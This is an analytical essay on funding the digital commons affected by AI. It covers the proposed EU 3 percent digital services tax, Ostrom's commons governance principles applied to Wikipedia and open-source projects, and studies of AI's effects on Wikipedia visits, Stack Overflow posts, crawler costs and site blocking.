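Some supporters of sharing AI's gains would tax large technology companies without working out who contributed what. A government can tax a company's profit without tracing it to particular web pages, just as it can fund a hospital without tracing the budget to particular taxpayers.

The EU is considering a tax of roughly this kind. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, revived a plan for a 3 percent digital services tax as part of the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. According to *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tax would cover companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million and digital revenue in the EU above €50 million. It would apply to their revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and trading in user data, and the Commission estimates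 it would raise about €5.9 billion a year. Parliament's version could raise up to €25 billion a year, according to figures one of its members gave Euronews for *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually for next budget* (2026).

The tax has a fair chance of becoming law but is not close to it. After leaders met on 26 November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026). Ireland has vowed to oppose it (Euronews, *EU budget talks*, 2026), and EU tax laws normally need every government's agreement. Costa's plan would bring the directive back to ministers in 2027 (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*, 2026).

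CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objects that the tax would fall hardest on American companies and that sellers and advertisers would end up paying it. In June Donald Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that tax American technology firms. A levy on AI revenue would probably carry the same risk.

The tax has an odd base for sharing the gains from AI. It doesn't cover chatbot subscriptions or fees for model access, so a company that earned all its income that way would owe nothing, while an online marketplace that had never trained a model would pay in full. Open Future's levy covers paid model access but may miss search engines that earn their money from advertising. A government that wanted to reach both kinds of company would need to tax both kinds of revenue.

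Supporters of the commons mainly object that a general tax would not tie the money to the commons. The €5.9 billion would go into the EU budget alongside money for farms, regions and defence, with no share reserved for Wikipedia, libraries or open-source projects. Governments could still choose to fund them. One percent of the yield would be €59 million a year, more than twice what stewards would get from a 30 percent share of a 1.5 percent levy on €5 billion of model revenue. But the tax would not oblige governments to do so, and stewards would have to compete for the money with much better organised lobbies.

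Neither a general tax nor a levy that pays commons institutions needs to trace individual contributions, so attribution is no reason to prefer the tax. The tax's advantages are that it has a much larger base and that nobody has to prove what a company trained on. Those matter a lot to someone who mainly wants AI's gains to reach the public, but less to someone who wants the archives and encyclopedias to stay online.

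## What commons governance theory supports

Keeping archives and encyclopedias online depends on many people maintaining something that most users don't pay for. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Supporters of payment often cite this work, especially the research of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, but her findings support some of the proposals much better than others.

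### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's answer

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource freely will ruin it. Suppose ten herders use one pasture that is already full. An extra cow earns its owner €100, but it eats grass that the other cows need, which costs the ten herders €150 in total. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, €15, and so gains €85. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until the grass is gone.

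Hardin's Econlib encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons*, written years after his original article, cites satellite photographs from 1974 as evidence. They showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in a devastated part of northern Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch, divided into five parts, whose owners moved their animals to a new part each year. The land outside the fence was open to any herd.

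Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, where anyone may take as much as they like and nobody sets rules. Many shared forests and fisheries instead have known members who have agreed on who may take what and when. In a chapter for *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she described users who spend a lot of time working out rules, obey them as long as they think most others do, check on one another and punish cheats at a loss to themselves. Standard economic theory predicted none of this. Under that theory, each person should prefer to leave rule-making to somebody else because everyone benefits from it.

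Ostrom and two economists, Roy Gardner and James Walker, also studied the problem in the laboratory. Eight players divided tokens between a private account that paid 5 cents a token and a shared account that paid 23 − X/4 cents a token, where X was the total number of tokens in it. A player with x tokens in the shared account therefore gained x(18 − X/4) cents over keeping them private. The group does best when X is 36, for a gain of 324 cents. But a player who takes the others' choices as given keeps adding tokens until 18 − X/4 − x/4 = 0. With eight such players, each puts in 8 tokens, X is 64 and the group gains only 128 cents. Players who couldn't communicate did even worse. When the researchers let players talk, they put fewer tokens in the shared account and earned more, although nobody could enforce their promises.

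Web crawling resembles the version of the game without communication, because the companies that copy a site and the volunteers who write it have no regular way to talk to each other.

### Eight principles and the evidence for them

Ostrom looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common but found none, because the rules varied too much from place to place. She then looked for more general features, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight that long-lasting systems tended to have and failed ones tended to lack.

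Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the list against 77 cases from 91 studies. Where a study gave enough detail, they recorded whether the community in each case had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two. In the table, a case fits a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it.

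| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2. What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 | 10.0 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 36 | 13 | 2.8 |
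| 4. Someone monitors the users and the resource | 50 | 13 | 3.8 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 | 11.7 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 7. Governments let users organise themselves | 35 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 8. Small groups belong to larger ones | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |

The two best-supported features are accountable monitors and contributions in proportion to benefits. In the Peruvian irrigation system of Huayncotas, every farmer helps maintain the canals in proportion to the land they irrigate. Two forests in Nepal show why it matters who the monitors answer to. In Jylachitti, households hired and paid the guards themselves and checked their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and villagers were taking too much wood by the end of the study.

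These ratios may be unreliable. Only 22 of the 77 cases had enough information to test proportionality, and researchers explaining a success may notice good rules more readily than those describing a collapse. Cause and effect can also be unclear. A study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, probably because villagers hire guards once they see damage. The association for nested groups just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065).

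Cox and colleagues also agree with the common criticism that the list leaves out important conditions. Communities seem to cooperate less when they depend less on the resource, and several studies found worse management where communities were better connected to outside markets. They conclude that the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

### From pastures to knowledge

*Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) extended the theory to information. Hess and Ostrom used "commons" for any shared resource that can bring individual and common interests into conflict, from a family refrigerator to the atmosphere. They acknowledged that sharing does not use up most knowledge, but warned that owners may enclose it, that people may pollute it, and that it may have nobody to sustain it.

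Peter Levine, who wrote a chapter of the book, explains its division of knowledge into ideas, artifacts and facilities. The facts in a Wikipedia article about a river, for example, are ideas and need no upkeep, but the article (an artifact) and the servers that host it (facilities) do.

Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg, three American law professors, built on this work with the Governing Knowledge Commons framework, a shared set of questions for case studies. In *Knowledge Commons* (2017), they connect their research to Hess and Ostrom's. Unlike a lake, a knowledge commons is constructed by people, who often produce its contents by sharing. Researchers using the framework therefore ask how a community drew its boundaries, who contributes, how open it is and what came of it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, compares two open AI datasets with similar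 questions in mind. Volunteers recorded speech for Common Voice knowing that anyone could use the recordings. The makers of LAION-5B gathered about five billion images and captions from the web, mostly from people who had never heard of the dataset.

The law professor Yochai Benkler explained in 2002 why people produce shared resources such as Wikipedia without wages or managers. He argued that this "commons-based peer production" works when a job divides into modules of varying size and the results are easy to combine. Wikipedia suits this well, because one person can correct a date in a minute and another can spend a month on an article. If Benkler is right, volunteers can keep writing without being paid for each contribution, and outside money is more useful for combining their work, which means checking edits and running the site.

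In a 2012 book, Charles Schweik and Robert English examined which open-source projects survive, using data on more than 170,000 projects hosted on SourceForge. According to Garrido-Merchán, they found that clear governance, low barriers to contribution and active maintenance separated lasting projects from abandoned ones. He regards these features as Ostrom's principles applied to software. This fits governance and maintenance, but low barriers are nearly the opposite of her first principle. A fishing village keeps outsiders away because each one takes fish, while a software project welcomes them because some will fix bugs. The principles about contributing therefore seem to transfer to digital commons more easily than those about keeping people out.

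James Boyle, another law professor, gave the enclosure argument its best-known form in 2003. He compared the growth of intellectual property rights over the public domain to the fencing of English common land. AI companies that train on Wikipedia don't enclose it in his sense, because the text remains available. Boyle worried about new rights over information, so his argument counts against a new copyright payment at least as much as against the companies.

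### AI training and the eight principles

Ostrom and Edella Schlager treated property as a bundle of five rights: to enter, to take, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell or lease those rights. Schlager found that fishers with the first three rights could organise themselves, and that those who could also exclude outsiders were better able to invest in their fishery. Wikipedia's licence gives everyone the first two rights over its text. Editors also manage the text, but they can't exclude anyone from it. The Wikimedia Foundation holds all five rights over its servers. This difference helps explain why Wikimedia can sell fast access to articles but not the articles themselves.

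Wikipedia follows most of the commons governance principles in how its editors work together. They write their own rules, warn vandals before blocking them, elect a committee to settle serious disputes, and work in language editions under one foundation. AI companies use Wikipedia's content but are outside these arrangements, so Wikipedia meets far fewer of the principles when the companies are counted as users.

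Nobody has defined who may use the commons and on what terms (principle 1), and open licences leave this undefined on purpose. Closing the site to non-members would be enclosure. Herders in Africa's Sahel have a more flexible arrangement, in which each group has priority in its home territory but others may use the land seasonally. An open site could similarly give human readers priority and admit bulk crawlers on conditions. Membership would then depend on the scale of use, so a company that copies ten million articles would take on duties that a student who reads ten would not.

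Two problems fall under principle 2. A company that takes everything contributes no more than a casual reader unless it chooses to, and some rules ignore local conditions. Dhulikhel's authorities, for example, banned all harvesting from their forest, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected, and compliance was very low. Tools that block every bot are similarly crude.

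Contributors have little say in the rules that apply to AI companies (principle 3). Companies decide what to collect, and legislators and judges decide what is lawful. Wikipedia editors can petition the government, as any citizen can.

Monitoring (principle 4) is probably the clearest failure. A steward can count visits from crawlers that identify themselves, but the published summaries of training data don't show which sites a company used. The European Commission enforces the duty to publish these summaries, so contributors are in much the same position as the villagers of Dhulikhel, whose guards answered to someone else.

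Penalties (principle 5) are close to all or nothing, since a site can block a crawler or sue its operator. Ostrom found that the first penalty in many communities was too small to outweigh the gain from cheating. She thought it showed offenders that others had seen the offence and still trusted them. A website could slow a crawler down, then charge its operator, then block it. Garrido-Merchán rates graduated penalties among the least developed parts of governance across AI, though his ratings on a four-point scale are one researcher's judgement.

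Disputes (principle 6) go to court. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and is still waiting for a ruling, and few volunteer projects could afford such a suit. The last two principles are better met. The law recognises foundations, cooperatives and open licences (principle 7). Many open projects belong to larger organisations (principle 8), but no organisation brings stewards and AI companies together.

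Proportional contribution is the theory's strongest basis for payment. A lot of field evidence supports it, and AI companies plainly don't meet it. But it justifies less money than many supporters expect. A farmer in Huayncotas who irrigates twice as much land does twice as much maintenance, but all the farmers together do only as much as the canals need. Suppose a steward spends €10 million a year and AI companies account for 30 percent of that cost. They would owe €3 million in total, and would owe the same if their sales doubled.

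Undefined membership, weak monitoring and the absence of contributors from rule-making are all failures, but weak monitoring matters most, because nobody can apply a proportional charge without knowing who took what. Defining members mostly helps by identifying who should pay. Contributor participation in rule-making has weaker support in the review, with 2.8 supporting cases for each opposing one, but it does the most to distinguish a governed commons from an ordinary tax.

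### Four ways to pay, compared

The table applies the principles to a statutory copyright payment, a levy that funds institutions, an equal dividend for all residents, and voluntary gifts from companies.

| Principle | Copyright payment | Levy for institutions | Universal dividend | Voluntary gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | For registered rightholders | Yes, if the law lists the stewards | Yes, all residents | No |
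| 2. Contributions match benefits | Companies contribute, but little goes to upkeep | Yes, for the stewards' share | Companies contribute, but nothing goes to upkeep | No |
| 3. A say in the rules | For members of collecting societies | Only if the law creates seats | Only as voters | No |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | Societies audit companies for their members | Officials check revenue | Officials check revenue | No |
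| 5. Growing penalties | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| 6. Cheap dispute settlement | In some countries | Undecided | Little to dispute | No |
| 7. Freedom to organise | Weaker if authors can't refuse | Weaker if sites lose opt-outs | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| 8. Nested groups | Yes, through agreements between societies | Possible | No | Rarely |

The copyright payment fits commons governance theory surprisingly well, because collecting societies are self-governing organisations with members, auditors and tariffs. But they are commons institutions for composers and authors, and most people who maintain the digital commons don't belong to one.

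A levy matches the theory best on contribution, but only for the money that reaches stewards, which is the smaller share in Open Future's version. That version would also end opt-outs, one of the few rules a website can now set for itself. A levy that kept opt-outs would do better on principle 7, but developers would get less in return for paying.

Dividends are hard to assess with commons governance theory because they aren't meant to maintain anything. An equal payment to everyone may be fair, but the recipients have no duty to look after the commons, and the payment gives them no reason to do so.

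Gifts meet almost none of the criteria in commons governance theory. A company can donate generously one year and stop the next, and it decides for itself how much is enough. The money can still be very useful to the project that receives it.

The contracts for bulk access that some stewards already offer match the principles more closely than any of the four. Wikimedia knows who its paying customers are, can measure what they fetch, and can slow down or cut off anyone who breaks the terms, though companies can still get around the contract by crawling the public site.

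### Does the theory apply to the web at all?

Rufus Pollock argues in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* that Hardin's pasture is the wrong comparison for knowledge, because overuse can't destroy knowledge. Hardin allowed that an unmanaged commons can work where nothing is scarce, as when early American settlers hunted game that bred faster than they could shoot it. Pollock thinks free-riding on production is the better comparison. One of ten night guards can safely nap, but the city is in danger if all ten do.

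Free-riding can be as damaging as overuse. Suppose every €1 spent on checking Wikipedia's articles is worth 20 cents to each of ten AI companies. Together they gain €2, but a company that pays alone gets back only 20 cents, so none of them pays. Ostrom's second principle covers this problem of contribution. Pollock's objection is therefore a good reason to stop talking about overgrazing, but not to give up on a charge for upkeep.

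Scale is a more serious difficulty. Ostrom's cases were mostly villages and fishing grounds, while the web has billions of users, most of whom will never meet. Hardin cited the Hutterites, North American religious communities that share property, and claimed that shame no longer keeps people honest once a colony approaches 150 members. Cox and colleagues studied only community-run systems and are unsure whether the principles hold at other scales, though they find it plausible that those on proportional costs, low-cost dispute settlement, participation and nesting do. According to *Open access versus the commons*, a research blog post from Sustaining Knowledge Commons, nobody knows how well principles drawn from physical resources apply to electronic ones.

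Ostrom's answer to governing large commons is nested organisation. In an irrigation system, for example, the farmers on each ditch manage it, and a larger body divides the water among ditches. On the web, editors could keep governing articles, foundations could represent the editors, and a joint body could deal with AI companies. Only a few dozen companies train large models on the whole web, so fewer parties would have to agree on contributions than in many irrigation systems. But these companies compete fiercely, and they may not depend on the commons enough to cooperate while their old copies of Wikipedia remain useful.

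Ostrom's early research suggests that a levy imposed by the state can be compatible with self-government, though critics can also argue that it is the opposite. She studied a groundwater basin on the California coast where so many companies and cities were pumping that seawater was seeping in. They met in a private association, went to court, and then asked the legislature and the voters to create a public district. The district charges pumpers for each unit of water they take and spends the money on refilling the basin. The levy is compulsory, but the users asked for it and helped design it. A European levy would come closer to that example if stewards, contributors and AI companies had shaped it together.

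### Upkeep, a say in the rules and past use

Commons theory can justify asking heavy users to contribute to the cost of keeping the commons accurate and online, and giving the people who maintain it a say in the rules those users follow. Revenue could be a rough guide to dividing the bill among companies, though it wouldn't determine the total. If stewards agreed that the commons needed €60 million a year, a company that earned a quarter of all AI revenue would pay €15 million.

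The theory gives almost no support to compensation for past training. In Ostrom's communities, members agree on a rule, someone checks that people follow it, and a first offence brings a small penalty. When AI companies copied openly licensed text years ago, there was no contribution rule for them to break. Anyone who wants them to pay for that period needs a different argument, such as copyright infringement or fairness. Huang and Siddarth suggest one when they write that compensation becomes more pressing if companies use data against its creators' interests. Whether companies do so depends on who is harmed and how much, which Ostrom's eight principles don't address.

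Under the principle of participation, farmers who pay for an irrigation canal help decide how to run it. If AI companies paid for the upkeep of Wikipedia, the same principle would entitle them to a say in the charge, including whether the stewards' budgets were reasonable. Supporters of payment rarely discuss this, and many editors would find it hard to accept, since these companies have a commercial interest in what the encyclopedia says about them. A sensible compromise would let the companies negotiate the size of the bill and how it is divided, but keep them out of decisions about content.

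## Whether AI use is weakening the commons

A fair charge for upkeep depends on how much AI companies harm the commons. AI might reduce visits to its sites, reduce contributions from volunteers, raise hosting costs through crawling, or lead owners to close their sites to everyone to keep crawlers out. Training, retrieval and crawling could each be responsible, and different companies would owe money in each case.

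### Visits to Wikipedia

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a model writes from retrieved web pages, shown above the ordinary search results. Google began showing them to American users by default in May 2024 but didn't start introducing them in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses that gap to estimate the effect on Wikipedia. It compares search-engine visits to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles, and to the English and French versions of a similar number. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so Overviews should have affected the English versions more.

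| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

The English articles would have averaged 3,764 visits after April 2024 if their traffic had followed the same trend as the German ones. They averaged 3,559, which is 5.45 percent fewer. The same comparison with the French articles shows a 4.82 percent loss. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million search visits a month.

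Most of the decline in the table therefore happened in editions where most readers couldn't see Overviews. Some of it is probably seasonal, since the earlier period is mostly winter.

This is causal evidence, but it depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel, which can be checked against only the five months before the launch. The result holds if later departures from parallel movement were up to 40 percent as large as the biggest one in those months (35 percent for French), but larger departures could overturn it. A shorter comparison with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5 percent, so the direction of the effect looks more certain than its size.

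However, the estimate averages over many readers who never saw an Overview. If only American readers were affected, their visits would have fallen by about 13 percent. That figure is probably too high, because Google extended Overviews to other countries during the period.

Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Before the study, Google had said that the total number of clicks it sends to websites was "relatively stable year-over-year" (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). Even if that's right, Wikipedia could be losing visits while other sites gain them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more commenting on Reddit after Overviews were introduced, which often link to it.

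A two-week experiment on 1,000 people also counts against Google's position. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that Agarwal and Sen (2026) found that Overviews cut clicks by 40 percent with no measurable improvement in how users rated their searches. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that the remaining clicks showed no measurable difference in time on site or in how often people went straight back to the search page. The drop in clicks is much bigger than Wikipedia's, perhaps because the volunteers were unusually active searchers.

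Wikimedia's figures show a larger decline but not its cause. Human page views fell 8 percent between March and August 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). Wikipedia gets more than 130 billion page views a year, so 8 percent is close to 900 million a month, about nine times the loss that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute to Overviews in 2024. Overviews have spread since then, and a lost search visit also means lost clicks from one article to the next, but that still leaves much of the decline unexplained, and chatbots and social media could account for some of it.

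Part of the 8 percent fall may also come from better counting. Heise's *Wikipedia* explains that Wikimedia noticed unusually high traffic from Brazil in May and June 2025, improved its bot detection and found that many of the apparent readers were bots built to look human. It then recounted traffic for March to August. If it didn't apply the same method to 2024, the comparison overstates the fall. Wikimedia's longer series for all its projects shows 16.8 billion page views a month in the year to June 2022, 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024 and 18.0 billion in the year to June 2025. Traffic was still higher than before ChatGPT.

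Some declines began long before AI summaries. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* found that views of articles on the most populous countries had been falling since 2010 and views of articles on colours since 2013. Those counts left out views on phones, so some readers had probably just switched devices.

Lost visits matter to Wikipedia mainly because readers become editors and donors, as the Wikimedia Foundation warned in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. There is some evidence that audience size affects how much volunteers contribute. When the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, editors outside the block cut their contributions by about 43 percent, according to a 2011 study by the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu. But the block removed most of the audience, and a 5 percent loss would presumably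 have a much smaller effect.

### Posts on Stack Overflow

The best evidence on contributions comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions and answers under an open licence. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

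Over the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 percent relative to those sites. By the end of April 2023 the gap was about 25 percent. The number of weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow were already falling by about 7,000 a year, from about 110,000 in 2016. At that rate they would have fallen by roughly 3,500 in those six months, but they fell by 20,000. Some Russian and Chinese programmers could also reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, so the true effect may be larger than 25 percent. Questions alone fell by 10 percent, a result that was only marginally significant.

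People who had posted before cut back most. First-time posters wrote about 8 percent less, and those with 1 to 100 earlier posts wrote over 20 percent less. The votes that posts received hardly changed, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't only replacing bad questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a study by Gordon Burtch and others that used a different method and found a fall of about 20 percent within 15 weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the Burtch study found no effect on Reddit, so people seem to be asking fewer technical questions in public without leaving online communities in general.

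Training is responsible here. ChatGPT at the time answered almost entirely from its parameters, without fetching pages.

Weekly posts had fallen to 30,000 by May 2024. How much of the later fall is due to AI is hard to measure, because capable models reached Russia and China and became good at mathematics, so these no longer provided a comparison unaffected by AI. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which questions disappeared, using a model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Easy questions disappeared mainly on popular topics that already had a lot of material.

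This is less alarming than the drop in total questions makes it seem, because another question about how to write a loop adds little to the commons. But the number of advanced questions may have fallen even though their share is now 3.6 times as large as before. It has fallen if the total number of questions has dropped by more than 72 percent. Posts had already halved by May 2024, and the site's traffic has kept falling sharply since.

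### Editing on Wikipedia

Evidence that AI has reduced editing on Wikipedia is much weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) tracked twelve language editions from January 2021 to January 2024, six of them in languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was banned or unavailable. It found no fall in edits or editors after ChatGPT's launch. Page views and visitors rose, though less in the languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was available.

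An average across whole editions could hide losses on particular articles. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius et al., 2025) looked for such losses by having GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular, fairly new articles, then comparing the articles it imitated well with those it imitated badly. In their first six months, the well-imitated articles lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others, a clear effect. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that result is only marginally significant. Articles older than ten months showed no significant effect on edits.

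Even the loss of views is only relative to the badly imitated articles. Views and edits of those articles rose after ChatGPT's launch, while the well-imitated ones changed little. ChatGPT may have prevented growth in the well-imitated articles, or interest in the other topics may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

Both studies end in 2023 or early 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) covers 25 years of English Wikipedia and compares different kinds of page. After ChatGPT's release, monthly edits fell relative to article edits, by 22 percent on project pages, where editors write policies and organise their work, and by 25 percent on their discussion pages. New users became more common on the discussion pages of articles. Wikipedia governs itself, so it could matter a lot if editors are spending less time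 on the rules. But ChatGPT may also have affected article editing, for example by making it quicker to write text, so the relative fall doesn't show that it drove anyone away from the project pages.

Wikipedia also had trouble keeping volunteers long before chatbots. The number of active editors on the English edition peaked in 2007 and then fell for years, and researchers have blamed stricter rules and automated tools that reject newcomers' edits. A decline in editing today wouldn't by itself be evidence that AI companies caused it.

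### What crawlers cost

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bandwidth for downloading images and other media had grown 50 percent since January 2024, and attributed the growth mainly to crawlers. Noroozian and colleagues point out that the load from crawlers made it harder to serve human readers during traffic spikes.

Bots cost Wikimedia more to serve than human readers do because they request different pages. People mostly read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of those in caches, which are servers close to the reader that can answer at lower cost. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests go on to the main data centre. Wikimedia says in slides about its bot traffic that bots make up 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. On those figures, an average bot page view produces about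 three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a human one.

Those numbers are direct measurements, so there is little doubt that bots raise costs. But they don't measure how much money is involved or what share of the bots belongs to AI companies. Search engines, archives and price-comparison services also run crawlers. Some AI crawlers collect training data while others fetch pages to answer a user's question, and server operators often can't tell which is which.

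Smaller hosts report similar problems. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source projects, said a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it over $5,000 in bandwidth charges. The GLAM-E Lab, which works with museums and libraries on open access, surveyed 43 institutions in 2025. Thirty-nine had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 attributed it to bots collecting AI training data. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer, and many were guessing about who ran the bots.

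AI also takes up volunteers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that about 20 percent of the security reports it received in 2025 were AI-generated and worthless, yet someone had to read each one. These reports come from users of AI models rather than the companies that train them, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for the lost time.

### Sites closing to crawlers

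*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how website owners reacted to AI training by tracking changes to the rules on the websites behind C4, a widely used training collection made from Common Crawl. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt files came to fully restrict about 5 percent of all the text in C4 and at least 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the text in C4.

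AI crawling is fairly clearly the cause, because many of the new robots.txt rules named AI companies' crawlers. The rules were most likely a response to crawling for training, since they spread before most AI products fetched web pages. But most of the restricted sites, including many news sites, were under ordinary copyright, so the figures are weak evidence about openly licensed projects. Wikipedia, for example, remains open to everyone.

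Blocking has become easier since then, and the 2024 figures are probably out of date. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Some hosts now make every visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can load a page, which takes very little computing for a single reader but adds up to a lot for a bulk crawler.

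Tools that block AI crawlers harm the commons mainly because they also block researchers and web archives. A historian studying how websites covered an election in 2026 may find that many of those sites are missing from the archives. A company with enough money can buy the same material from the publishers, so the restrictions hinder people who collect data for public purposes more than they hinder the largest AI developers.

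### Open-source maintainers and lost attention

Many people maintain open-source software partly because it brings them attention. A programmer who reads a library's documentation may hire its author, report a bug or buy the paid version. In "vibe coding", a person describes the software they want and an AI agent builds it. The agent chooses the libraries and writes the code that uses them, so the person may never learn which libraries are in the program. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how this affects open-source software.

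In the model, developers pay to create a package without knowing how good it will be. They then release it only if the reward from its users covers the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Each user picks a package and chooses whether to use it directly or through an agent. If v is the share who use an agent, then

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where ζ is how productive the agent is compared with direct use, and θ is how readily users switch. At ζ = 1 half of users choose the agent. With θ = 3, an agent that is a third more productive (ζ = 1.33) attracts about 70 percent of them.

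Agents help open source by making software cheaper to build. They hurt it because, in the main version of the model, only direct users reward a maintainer, so the reward per user falls to (1 − v) of its old level. The total reward supports fewer packages, and in the long run

packages released = (1 − v) × the old number

With Koren and colleagues' preferred parameters and 70 percent of use going through agents, the formulas give these results:

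| Long-run outcome at v = 0.7 | Change |
|---|---|
| Projects developers start | −74% |
| Packages they release | −70% |
| Average quality of released packages | −5% |
| Benefit to users, including the gain from agents | −36% |

Users end up worse off because they have far fewer packages to choose from, even though each one is easier to use. Developers would start as many projects as before only if the reward per user fell by no more than 11 percent. For that, people who use agents would have to bring in about 84 percent as much as direct users do, or 84 percent of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants.

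All of these numbers come from assumptions. Koren and colleagues took one key parameter, how easily users switch between packages, from research on video games. The model does not estimate how many packages have disappeared. It predicts that developers start more projects in the short run, before ordinary users adopt agents, so a boom in new code would be consistent with the model.

The model assumes that AI lowers the cost of building software but not the fixed cost of releasing and maintaining it, which looks especially doubtful now. The number of packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by that fixed cost. If the reward fell by 70 percent and agents that write documentation and fix bugs cut the fixed cost by 70 percent too, the number of packages wouldn't change. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, so some reduction in the fixed cost seems likely, though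 reviewing bad AI-generated reports raises it.

The observed evidence is much thinner than the theory. Koren and colleagues mainly point to Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen close to 80 percent. This fits the model's prediction, since many customers discover the company's paid products through the documentation. But it is one company with no comparison group, and competitors or a saturated market could account for some of the lost revenue.

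### Which companies the evidence points to

| Harm | AI use responsible | Type of evidence | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer visits to Wikipedia | Retrieval for search summaries | Causal for 2024, unclear for the larger fall since | Search companies |
| Fewer posts on Stack Overflow | Training | Causal for the first six months | Companies that sell chatbots |
| Less editing on Wikipedia | Unclear | Mixed, with small or no effects | Nobody on present evidence |
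| Higher hosting costs | Crawling, for training and retrieval | Measured directly, but not by company | Crawler operators |
| Sites closing | Crawling, mainly for training | Measured directly, with AI named in many rules | Hard to assign |
| Less reward for open-source maintainers | Training and retrieval in coding agents | A theoretical model and one company's figures | Companies that sell coding agents |

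Open Future's levy would have little effect on Google's AI Overviews, the product with the best causal evidence of reducing visits to Wikipedia, because the levy leaves out retrieval and may miss free products. Competition law might affect Overviews sooner. In September 2025 an American judge refused to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI products, because no publisher had testified. But Radsch notes that authorities in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India are now examining how Google's AI search affects publishers.

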